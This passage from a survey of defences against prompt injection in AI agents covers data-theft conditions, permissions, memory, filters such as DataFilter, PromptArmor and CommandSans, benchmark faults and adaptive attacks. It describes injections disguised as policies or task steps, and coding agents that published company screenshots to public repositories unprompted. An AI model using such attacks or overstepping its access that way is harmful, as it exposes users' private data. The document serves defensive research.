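Information-flow control is a more precise way to protect data that the agent must see. As Lahjouji and Colaco describe it, each value carries a label that follows it when the system combines it with other data, and a policy limits where labelled data may go. A bank could allow an account balance in the reply to the user but block it from any email. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so to be safe, the software would have to assume that anything the model writes after seeing the balance might contain it.

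### Three conditions for data theft

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft but makes the agent less useful.

| Condition removed | How a developer could remove it | What the user loses |
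|---|---|---|
| Private data | Run the agent without the user's accounts or files | Help with email, calendars and anything personal |
| Untrusted content | Let the agent read only text from approved sources | Web search, reviews and incoming email |
| Outward channel | Block messages and web requests to unapproved addresses | Bookings and replies that need no approval |

The first condition, access to private data, is hard to give up because it is one of the main reasons people connect tools to an agent. The second, exposure to untrusted content, is easy to overlook. For example, anyone can send a message to an email account, even though the account seems like a private source. Outward channels are also more common than they seem, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by showing the user a link to click.

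By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen affected products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. This fix often removes the least functionality, because the assistant can still read private documents and answer questions about them. It does not stop attacks with aims other than stealing data.

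No company does this for people who assemble their own agents from separate tools. A single tool can meet all three conditions. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offered a connector that could read public comments written by anyone, open the user's private projects, and post proposed changes where others could see them.

A restaurant booking needs all three conditions because the agent has to read the restaurant's page and send the restaurant a form with the user's name on it. A developer can therefore limit each condition but not remove it, for example by selecting the data fields in advance and allowing the form to go only to that restaurant. An attack that still succeeds would then expose the user's name and phone number but not other private data, such as their medical history.

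### Narrow and temporary permissions

Permissions determine which records an agent can open and what it can do with them. A narrow permission might let a restaurant-booking agent see whether Friday evening is free without reading the names of the user's other appointments, and it might expire once the restaurant confirms the table. An old permission is a risk even if nobody uses it. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and access to company systems.

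Permissions also matter when there is no attacker. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a leak from more than 300 organisations that included customers' billing records. According to *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026), developers had asked their agents for pictures of a program before and after a change. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach pictures to a proposed change, so the agents created new public projects, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them.

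Access to private data and a way to send it out were enough to cause this leak, without any hostile text. Existing checks were likely to miss it because 93% of cases involved screenshots under an employee's personal account, outside what companies monitor, and software that scans for leaked passwords usually reads text, not images. An agent without permission to create public projects would have had to tell the developer that it could not show the pictures.

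### Short-lived memory

Anything an agent saves can leak later, after people have forgotten it is there. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that when a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to stop asking for approval, the agent records this in a settings file, and the record can include passwords or access keys. Some developers then published the file along with their code. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files, and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of projects and saved transcripts of conversations with agents.

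Memory is riskier still when several agents or people share it. In a group of agents, one compromised member can collect what the others pass on. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) tested checks on whether each flow of information is appropriate for its recipient. Without protection, compromised agents obtained an average of 2.90 private memory items they should not have seen. The most thorough check reduced the average to 0.16 and kept between 76.8% and 96.2% of the group's usefulness. A version that used fewer resources reduced it to 0.35 and kept between 84.4% and 98.8%.

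A single agent that serves several people cannot benefit from such checks between agents. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of systems with multiple users, gives this arrangement the worst possible score for visibility by definition, because the shared context always holds something that one user should not see. Separate memories for each user would avoid this but would make the agent worse at coordinating the users' plans.

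Deleting an agent's memory after each task limits what can leak, but a user with a peanut allergy then has to mention it at every restaurant booking. A sensible compromise is to save the allergy, which matters for later bookings, and delete the restaurant's messages and the card number used for the deposit.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding agent leaked working passwords after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. Such files often mix harmless settings with passwords, so an agent looking for one setting also reads the passwords. Telling the agent to be more careful may help only until the next session, when it can forget the warning. A tool that returns only the requested setting works in every session because it does not rely on the agent's memory.

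## Filtering injected instructions out of content

An agent with little access to private data can still obey an injected instruction to pay the wrong person or delete a file. A sanitiser tries to prevent this by deleting the instruction before the agent reads it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) sets two goals for a sanitiser, to neutralise injected instructions and to keep as much harmless, task-relevant text as possible. The sanitiser has to do this without knowing where in a page the hostile text is or relying on formatting to find it.

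### What to delete

A sanitiser can delete anything irrelevant to the user's task, anything malicious, or anything written as an instruction to an AI system. The table shows how each rule applies to a restaurant's web page during a booking.

| Text on the page | Delete the irrelevant | Delete the malicious | Delete instructions to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef's life story | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |
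| A request to mention allergies when booking | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, if the sanitiser can tell that it addresses people |
| A planted review telling assistants to send the user's medical history | Deletes, unless it seems to be part of booking | Deletes, if the sanitiser recognises the attack | Deletes |
| A rival's false claim that the restaurant has closed | Keeps | Keeps, unless the sanitiser can check the claim | Keeps |

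Judging relevance requires understanding the task. The sanitiser in *CausalArmor* (2026), for instance, is a language model that receives the user's request and has to keep only the facts relevant to it. To judge malice, a filter has to judge intent, which the text may not show. For example, a request for money is normal in a bill but suspicious in a restaurant review.

Deleting all instructions avoids that judgement, but it also removes the many instructions found in harmless text. *VIGIL* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule to tool descriptions, deleting any sentence with a word such as "must" or "should". A tool description can still explain what the tool does without those sentences, but an email might lose its main point.

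### DataFilter: a filter that sees the task

DataFilter tests outside text for both relevance and form. Wang and colleagues observed that injections are usually commands, which are easy to recognise, but the AgentDojo test environment also contains harmless commands, such as an email listing the week's tasks. DataFilter therefore reads the user's request together with the outside text. When the researchers trained a version without the request, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the filter also removed harmless commands.

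The training data came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The researchers used about 19,000 examples that pair an instruction with a text to work on:

1. They kept a clean copy of each example, to teach the filter to leave harmless text alone.
2. They made three attacked copies by inserting an instruction from another example, each in a different style of attack. The insertion could come at the start, in the middle or at the end.
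3. In 35% of the attacked copies, they first cut off some or all of the original text. Early versions of the filter had tended to invent an ending after deleting an injection, and these copies taught it to stop where the text stopped.
4. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, to reproduce each text without the inserted instruction.

If *u* is the user's request, *x* the outside text and *x*_clean the text without the injection, training minimises

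−log *q*(*x*_clean | *u*, *x*),

where *q* is the probability the filter gives to writing exactly the clean text.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the most effective attack on AgentDojo succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence and never with DataFilter. With the filter, the highest success rate of the four attacks was 1.2%, for a plain instruction with no attempt at persuasion. When there was no attack, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it. The filter added less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task.

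Wang and colleagues also tested attacks on the filter itself. Injections that people had written to fool it succeeded at most 1% of the time. In a much stronger attack, a leading language model that knew about the defence repeatedly revised the injections. This attack succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 100% with no defence. Some successful injections were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task. A filter that judges relevance is vulnerable to this because the attacker can often guess the task and write something relevant to it.

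### PromptArmor: detect, then delete

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a language model with no special training to check outside text for injections. If the model finds one, it copies out the injection, and separate software deletes the matching passage. The model may change spaces or punctuation when copying, so the software looks for the same words in the same order and allows other characters between them. DataFilter, by contrast, writes out the whole text again, so it could introduce errors into parts that contained no attack.

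The table shows results on AgentDojo for an agent running on GPT-4.1. An attack counted as successful if any of four versions worked.

| Model checking the text | Clean texts flagged | Injections missed | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 72.0% |
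| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

GPT-4.1 carried out more than half of the attackers' goals when it acted as an agent, but found almost every injection when it was used as a checker. A model can apparently recognise injections much more reliably when that is its only job. These attacks also used well-known wording, which makes them easier to recognise.

The checker has to be fairly capable. GPT-3.5 could not explain what "prompt injection" meant, and without a definition it missed 60.2% of the attacks. Adding a definition reduced the misses but caused most of its false alarms. The smallest model tested, Qwen3 0.6B, flagged 62.6% of clean texts when it answered immediately and missed 75.7% of attacks when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors either way.

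Shi and colleagues did not report how many tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. PromptArmor's code was not public, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version and found that it lowered completion from 81.4% to 72.2%. They attribute the drop to the deletion of harmless text, which seems inconsistent with a false alarm rate below 1%. Wang and colleagues also reworded the instructions to the checker and used a different model as the agent, which may explain part of the difference.

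Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor adaptively with AgentVigil, a program that revises attack templates according to which ones succeed. The best templates it developed against the defended agent succeeded only 0.34% of the time. But even with no defence, those templates succeeded only 37.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for templates developed against an undefended agent. The search had therefore produced fairly weak attacks, so the result is little evidence of how PromptArmor would perform against a more skilful attacker. The stronger attack that succeeded against DataFilter in 83% of cases succeeded against PromptArmor in 93%.

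### CommandSans: no instructions in data

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) applies an old principle of computer security, that data should not contain executable instructions. Its filter deletes any instruction to an AI system, whether or not it is harmful. It keeps instructions to people, such as an email asking its recipient to send in an application.

The researchers used GPT-4 to mark the instructions to AI in 4,000 texts from existing datasets, none of which contained deliberate attacks. They then trained a classifier with 279 million weights on these texts to label whether each token is part of such an instruction. Software deletes the tokens labelled as instructions and passes on the rest. The researchers deliberately chose a small classifier that cannot follow instructions, though an attacker can still cause it to mislabel text.

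A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on 5,431 artificial tool results containing attacks, with random characters added to some texts. The table shows both versions' results on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Filter | Attack success | Completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 34.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | CommandSans | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | CommandSans* | 3.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 5.0% | 88.7% |
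| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans* | 0.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 16.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans | 2.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans* | 0.8% | 74.2% |

Das and colleagues report no significant loss of utility, although Gemini's task completion rate fell by 11 percentage points with the original filter. GPT-4o completed more tasks with either filter than without one. There were only 97 tasks, so chance could account for much of the variation.

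They also trained a similar classifier to mark only malicious instructions. It left GPT-4o with an attack success rate of 21.9%, which supports their view that a model can learn to recognise instructions to AI more easily than malicious instructions. A conventional detector, which stops the agent whenever it flags a possible attack, blocked every attack but let GPT-4o complete only 7.2% of its tasks.

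On BIPIA, a benchmark with subtler injections, the original filter reduced attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%, but CommandSans* reduced it only to 26.5%. Training on examples of attacks, which helped on some other tests, therefore hurt on this one. For questions about computer code, the original filter made almost no difference (attack success was 35.5% without it and 35.0% with it). It had removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

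A filter that looks for instructions may also struggle with documents full of formal commands. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesises that such a filter could mistake the "shall" in a legal contract for an instruction to an AI, but does not test this.

Das and colleagues also invited expert attackers to try to get past the filter in a simple email agent. The attackers had the source code but not the classifier's weights, and could see which parts of their emails the filter had deleted. Their success rate was 34.4% with the filter off and 2.8% with it on. Most of the successful emails disguised words so that the classifier misread them, and one of 360 submissions presented the attacker's demand as a compliance rule.

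CommandSans* stopped every attack that used disguised words and reduced the overall attack success rate to 1.7%. But the researchers trained it after the challenge, so the attackers could not adapt to it. They acknowledge that the compliance rule exposes a limit of the whole approach, because text can influence an agent without telling it to do anything.

### A minimiser and a sanitiser together

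Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested how much protection two simple filters could give. Both are ordinary language models with a short set of instructions, and they stand on either side of each tool:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a search or a payment.
2. The minimiser reads the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed call, and removes confidential details that the call does not need.
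3. The tool runs.
4. The sanitiser reads the task and the tool's result. It rewrites the result without anything that asks the agent to do something unrelated to the task, and explains what it removed.

If *t* is the user's task, *a* the proposed call, *T* the tool, M the minimiser and S the sanitiser, the agent receives

S(*T*(M(*a*, *t*)), *t*).

Unlike AirGapAgent's minimiser, this one works on a proposed call *a* from an agent that may already have read hostile text, but the attacker still cannot alter the user's task *t*.

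The table gives the main results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For comparison, it includes an injection detector and a defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result.

| Defence | Attack success | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Minimiser | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitiser | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
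| Repeated request | 27.8% | 85.5% | 67.3% |
| Detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |

The minimiser mainly stopped attacks that tried to send out personal or other unnecessary data. It also removed details the tool needed, so the agent completed fewer tasks. Adding it to the sanitiser made no difference to the attack success rate, which was already zero, and reduced task completion by another 16 percentage points.

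The sanitiser's effect on task completion is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper's appendix gives 67.7% instead of 74.1% for tasks completed with no attack. In the appendix results, most of the loss came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where completion fell from 92.1% to 60.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly with the sanitiser. They attributed two failures to its deletions and seven to the agent's own mistakes. But the agent had done better on these tasks without the sanitiser, so the rewriting may also have contributed to some of those seven.

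The same sanitiser also reduced attack success on other benchmarks without any adjustment. On τ-bench, which simulates conversations with users, attack success fell from 56.1% to 0%, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without the sanitiser. On InjecAgent, a set of prewritten tool results, attack success fell from 8.3% to 0.3%. On Agent Security Bench, it fell from 68.8% to 16.3%, which is inconsistent with the paper's claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this result to the way Agent Security Bench counts attacks.

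### Faults in the benchmarks

In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information the agent needs. In one task, the agent must pay a bill, but the injection overwrites the amount and the payee's account. The agent cannot pay the bill even if it ignores the attack, so the benchmark records a failure.

AgentDojo can also mark a completed task as a failure. In one task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The check requires exactly one new message in Alice's inbox, so the agent fails if it sends her the correct summary and another message.

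Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected both problems. Under one of the standard attacks, the undefended agent's task completion then rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, nearly matching the 72.6% it reached with the sanitiser. One likely reason is that an agent can get credit under the corrected checks for doing the user's task even if it also does the attacker's. Task completion under attack therefore has to be read alongside attack success, which the sanitiser still kept close to zero.

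Agent Security Bench has a more basic fault. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses a tool that the attacker controls, but the benchmark adds that tool to the agent's selection even when the agent did not choose it. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success without a defence fell from about 70% to 9.3%, and with the sanitiser it was 2.6%.

The benchmark also gives full marks to an agent that calls the right tools in the wrong order. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step.

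InjecAgent does not measure utility, so it cannot show how much useful work a defence prevents. Some of its attacks are also hard to tell from ordinary data. One injected result requests priority for an emergency vehicle at certain junctions, which could be a legitimate message in a traffic system. The version of its attacks meant to be stronger was less effective against GPT-4o than the basic version (3.8% compared with 8.3%), probably because its blatant wording resembles attacks that newer models have learned to ignore.

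Because of these faults, Agent Security Bench overstates how often attacks succeed, and AgentDojo can understate how useful an agent is under attack. But the familiar, fixed wording in all of these benchmarks makes filters look stronger than they are.

### A three-stage attack

To test the filters against less familiar wording, Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed a three-stage attack in which each stage ran only if the previous one failed. The first used one of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The second used seven templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. In the third, a language model that knew about the defence revised the injection over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The table shows the cases each stage added, as a share of all cases.

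| Defence | Standard attack | Disguised injection | Revised injection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitiser | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the gap to how each filter removes text. PromptArmor must identify and quote the injection, and any text it does not quote reaches the agent. The sanitiser writes a new version of the tool's result, so hostile text has an effect only if it survives the rewriting.

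They ran this test only on the Slack tasks, where the sanitiser also did the most damage to ordinary work. They did not report results for the minimiser, so the study does not show whether it would have stopped some of the attacks that got past the sanitiser. Stopping those attacks would be the best reason to use the minimiser despite its drawbacks, since it added no security against the weaker attacks.

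### When the user's task is in the email

All three deletion rules assume that the user has said what to do and that outside text only supplies facts. But people often give agents vaguer requests. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) calls a task context-dependent if the agent must read something to know what to do, as when a user asks it to do what Alice requested in her email.

Let *u* be the user's request, *C* everything the agent has read, and π the agent's way of choosing an action. The correct action is

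π(*u*, *C*),

and *u* alone does not determine it. An attacker changes *C* so that the agent chooses a different action. A filter that deletes every instruction from *C* would delete Alice's request too, leaving the agent with nothing to do.

Relevance to the task does not distinguish legitimate text from injected instructions that resemble the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker adds a note to the bill asking for a service charge to be paid to a second account. The note is about paying the bill, and following it requires the same payment tool. It may not look malicious either, since real bills include extra charges. A defence that allows only the tools needed for the task would still permit the second payment.

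ARGUS leaves the text in place and checks each action before the agent carries it out:

1. At the start, a model reads the user's request and writes down three conditions that every action must meet, such as staying within the type of task the user asked for.
2. As the agent works, ARGUS records which text led to which action, and what the agent read as a result.
3. A model divides each new text into passages and labels them benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing trustworthy supports. If a bill cites a company policy, for example, the agent must have found that policy elsewhere.
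4. Before an action that changes something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces each detail back to the passages that support it.
5. If any support comes from an anomalous passage, another model checks whether the benign passages would justify the action by themselves.
6. ARGUS also checks the action against the three conditions. It then allows the action, or blocks it and gives the agent a hint about what to verify.

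In the electricity example, the bill supports the main payment, but nothing trustworthy supports the service charge, so ARGUS blocks that payment. ARGUS leaves the anomalous passage visible to the agent. In early experiments, deleting all such passages reduced utility, because many were harmless and some were useful later.

### How well ARGUS works

Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a benchmark of 40 context-dependent tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. They combined each task with eight types of attack written to fit the surrounding text, making 320 cases. Both the agent and ARGUS ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table compares ARGUS with some of the other defences they tested.

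| Defence | Attack success | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Mark outside text as data | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Allow only the tools the task needs | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for matching actions, stopped the most attacks but also blocked much legitimate work. ARGUS offered the best balance, though the agent completed only about a third of its tasks under attack, slightly fewer than with no defence. A user whose bill contained an injection would usually avoid a fraudulent payment but would often have to pay the real bill themselves.

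Labelling passages mattered most. Treating every passage as benign raised attack success to 25.0%, while removing any of the other checks raised it to between 7.5% and 11.2%. ARGUS therefore depends heavily on a language model that reads the attacker's text, so premise 4 still applies. However, a mistake by that model is less serious than a mistaken deletion, because later checks can still allow a legitimate action or block a harmful one.

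The comparison did not include DataFilter, PromptArmor or CommandSans. The case against deletion in context-dependent tasks therefore rests on the argument about Alice's email and on the early experiments with deleting anomalous passages. DataFilter might do better than CommandSans here because it would have access to the user's request to follow Alice's instructions. It would still have to distinguish her instructions from any that someone else had added to her email.

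Weng and colleagues also gave people a full description of ARGUS and a record of how it had handled each attack, and asked them to rewrite the attacks to get past it. The attacks' success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%. Most of the increase came from false messages between agents, which succeeded in 6 of 40 cases, up from 1. The researchers ran each rewritten attack once, so they did not test an attacker who keeps revising after each failure.

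One of the rewritten attacks shows that ARGUS cannot check whether a document is genuine. A forged invoice gave the attacker's account as the only account to pay. Everything the agent had read supported the payment, and the user had asked for it. Weng and colleagues suggest checking who issued such a document and comparing it with other records.

### Using deleted text as evidence

A sanitiser can also help decide which actions are safe. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) deletes suspicious text with fixed rules instead of a language model, but keeps a record of what it deleted. The rules cover text that addresses the agent about its task, forged user messages, and claims that someone's bank account has changed.

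Before the agent sends a message or payment, software checks whether the recipient came from the user or from a trusted field, such as the sender field of an email. If it came from neither, the software normally blocks the action. A language model can approve some exceptions, for example when the user asks the agent to send a report to an address in the meeting notes, but it can never approve a recipient that appears in text the sanitiser deleted. In a test without the sanitiser, the model approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. With the sanitiser on, the account number was in the deleted text, so the software blocked the transfer without calling the model.

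SPILLWAY stopped every attempt by AgentDojo's standard attack to redirect an action to the attacker, with three different models as the agent. One of its deletion rules matches that attack's exact template, so the sanitiser may work less well against attacks worded differently. The recipient check does not depend on wording, because it is based on where an address or account number came from. However, it cannot stop an agent from sending false information to the right person.

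## How filters fare against attackers who adapt

Filters stop nearly all injections with familiar wording, but a model that kept revising its attacks got past DataFilter 83% of the time. Premise 4 assumes that the filter can withstand an adversary, so the most informative tests are those in which someone tries hard to beat it.

### How an attacker misleads a filter

A filter built from a language model learns from examples what an injection looks like. An attacker can search for text that the filter classes as harmless but the agent still follows. Attackers of image recognition systems had already fooled a classifier and its detector at the same time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in filters for prompt injection.

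Many of the injections that worked did not look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's goal as an office policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. A filter that checks only the text cannot reliably distinguish a false policy from a real one, and a stricter filter will also block more genuine policies.

Text written to suit the user's task can also fool a filter that judges relevance, as DataFilter's results showed. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that deletes passages irrelevant to the user's question. In its test, the attacker knows how the filter works and plants two passages on the document's topic. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on ordinary documents and 23.2% on longer ones. Two defences that rely on reminders or instructions to the model did far worse on ordinary documents, with attack success rates of 61% and 80%. The filter's developers designed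 this attack, so an outsider might find a stronger one.

### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on an earlier system. Developers often train their filters on similar attacks, so a good score may mean only that the filter has learned to recognise those attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attackers will always write something outside the test set. In their experience, defences that reported attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

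*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks. With the small model Qwen3 4B as the agent, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the difference is probably due to the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 already known to be vulnerable.

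### A small miss rate over many attempts

Even an attacker who never adapts can succeed by trying often enough. Suppose a filter misses 0.47% of injections, about the rate that Shi and colleagues measured when o4-mini did the checking. If every attempt has the same chance *m* of getting through, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

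With *m* = 0.0047 and *n* = 1,000, the result is 1 − 0.9953¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The table shows the same calculation for other miss rates and numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Filter misses 5% | Filter misses 0.47% | Filter misses 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.47% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.6% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.1% | 1% |

To keep the chance of any injection getting through at 1% over 1,000 attempts, a filter could miss only one injection in 100,000. No filter described so far comes close to that, and an attacker can easily send 1,000 emails.

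An agent may ignore an injection that the filter misses. In Shi and colleagues' test with o4-mini, about 0.1% of attacks achieved the attacker's goal. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker sends the same text 1,000 times to a filter that always classifies the same text the same way, the chance of success stays at 0.47%. A filter's mistakes also tend to cluster, so it may catch every version of one type of attack and miss most versions of another. An attacker who finds a type that the filter usually misses can keep using it.

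Attackers also learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The November 2026 study by Kurakin and colleagues gives some evidence of this. The most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attack in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries but in only 66% over the full 320. If each try had kept the same chance of success, the model would have resisted in about 74%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 34% to 10%, which matches a constant chance of success. Even that suggests some learning, because the easiest scenarios fall first and progress on the rest should slow down if attackers don't improve. With only 100 scenarios, luck may also have affected these figures.

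The effect was much clearer when attackers could reuse what they had learned in earlier scenarios. In one experiment, Argon started with no saved strategies and had 150 tries at each scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it could not save what it learned, and in 95% when it could add successful strategies to a shared list.

The attacker's ability also mattered. Three Gemini Flash models each had 150 tries per scenario against Argon and never succeeded, whereas Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios. Argon was better than the weaker attackers at making its demand look like a necessary part of the user's task and at rewording it to avoid suspicion. A defence's measured resistance can therefore become outdated when a stronger attacking model appears.

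The researchers ran these tests with the Gemini models' external safeguards off. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure, so a model could not resist the attacks just by recognising harm. In a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with the safeguards on, attackers had 25 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six of the scenarios. The two tests used different attackers and scenarios, so comparing them does not show how much the safeguards helped.

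### Twelve defences, four of them filters

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed text, scored the results and revised the most promising versions. Software did this in some tests, and people did it by hand in others, as part of a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

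The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%.

Four of the 12 defences were filters that flag suspicious text. Three are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks, and the fourth is Google's Model Armor, whose design is not public. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The last column gives the median number of tries before its first success, excluding scenarios where it never succeeded.

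| Filter | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the fixed attack's success, so the adaptive attack had little protection to overcome. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and resisted the adaptive one best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. All four filters slowed the attacker, though 46 tries is still very few for an automated attack.

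The automated attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider usually cannot. The people in the contest had less information but did better. On the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attempted, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth using because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attackers.

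### Later tests of filters and other defences

An attacker can also train a model to break a defence. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model that had access only to the defended system's replies. Strong defences blocked nearly all of the model's early attempts, so the training gave extra weight to the rare successes. A defence that lets through one attempt in several hundred may therefore give an attacker enough successes to train on.

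The attack model was trained on only 100 examples from one dataset, but it also worked on other kinds of task. Yin and colleagues tested eight defences across 13 datasets, and none both resisted the attack model and kept utility high when there was no attack.

Results with a newer agent are more encouraging. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard and found that adaptive attacks succeeded only 8.2% of the time. This is probably due largely to the model itself, which resisted more than 90% of fixed attacks without a filter. PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero, but lowered task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%.

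*AutoDojo* also found that agents were easier to hijack when the user left more decisions to them. In banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when requests were most open-ended and 13.9% of the time when they were fully specified. If the user says exactly whom to pay and how much, an injected instruction has fewer decisions to influence.

### Checking output in ordinary code

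A filter can check what leaves the system instead of what enters it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues) tested this approach in April 2026. Three secrets were placed in a chatbot's instructions: a login token, a database access code and a code for escalating problems. An attacking model then posed as the user and tried to extract them. These attacks were jailbreaks, since they came from the user.

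The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the most successful and revised them for the next round. Each secret in a reply added 0.30 to the leak score, while the chatbot's name and phrases copied from its instructions added less. The researchers classed scores of 0.9 and above as critical.

They tested nine configurations. With no defence, the chatbot revealed all its secrets within ten rounds. The table shows how long seven others lasted.

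| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screen incoming messages with fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Tell the model never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Rank the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| State the security rules at the start and end | 277 |
| Check replies in ordinary code | None in 500 rounds |
| All of the above | None in 500 rounds |

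The screen on incoming messages failed first, even though one of its two layers was a Gemini 2.5 Pro classifier. Short tests would have missed these failures. No defence in the table had a critical leak in the first 25 rounds, and most of the later leaks came suddenly after a long period of scores near zero.

The output check is a short, ordinary program that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. An attacker cannot persuade it to make an exception, because it compares characters without interpreting them. It also only has to recognise a known list of secrets, while a filter on incoming text has to recognise every possible way of asking for them. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000.

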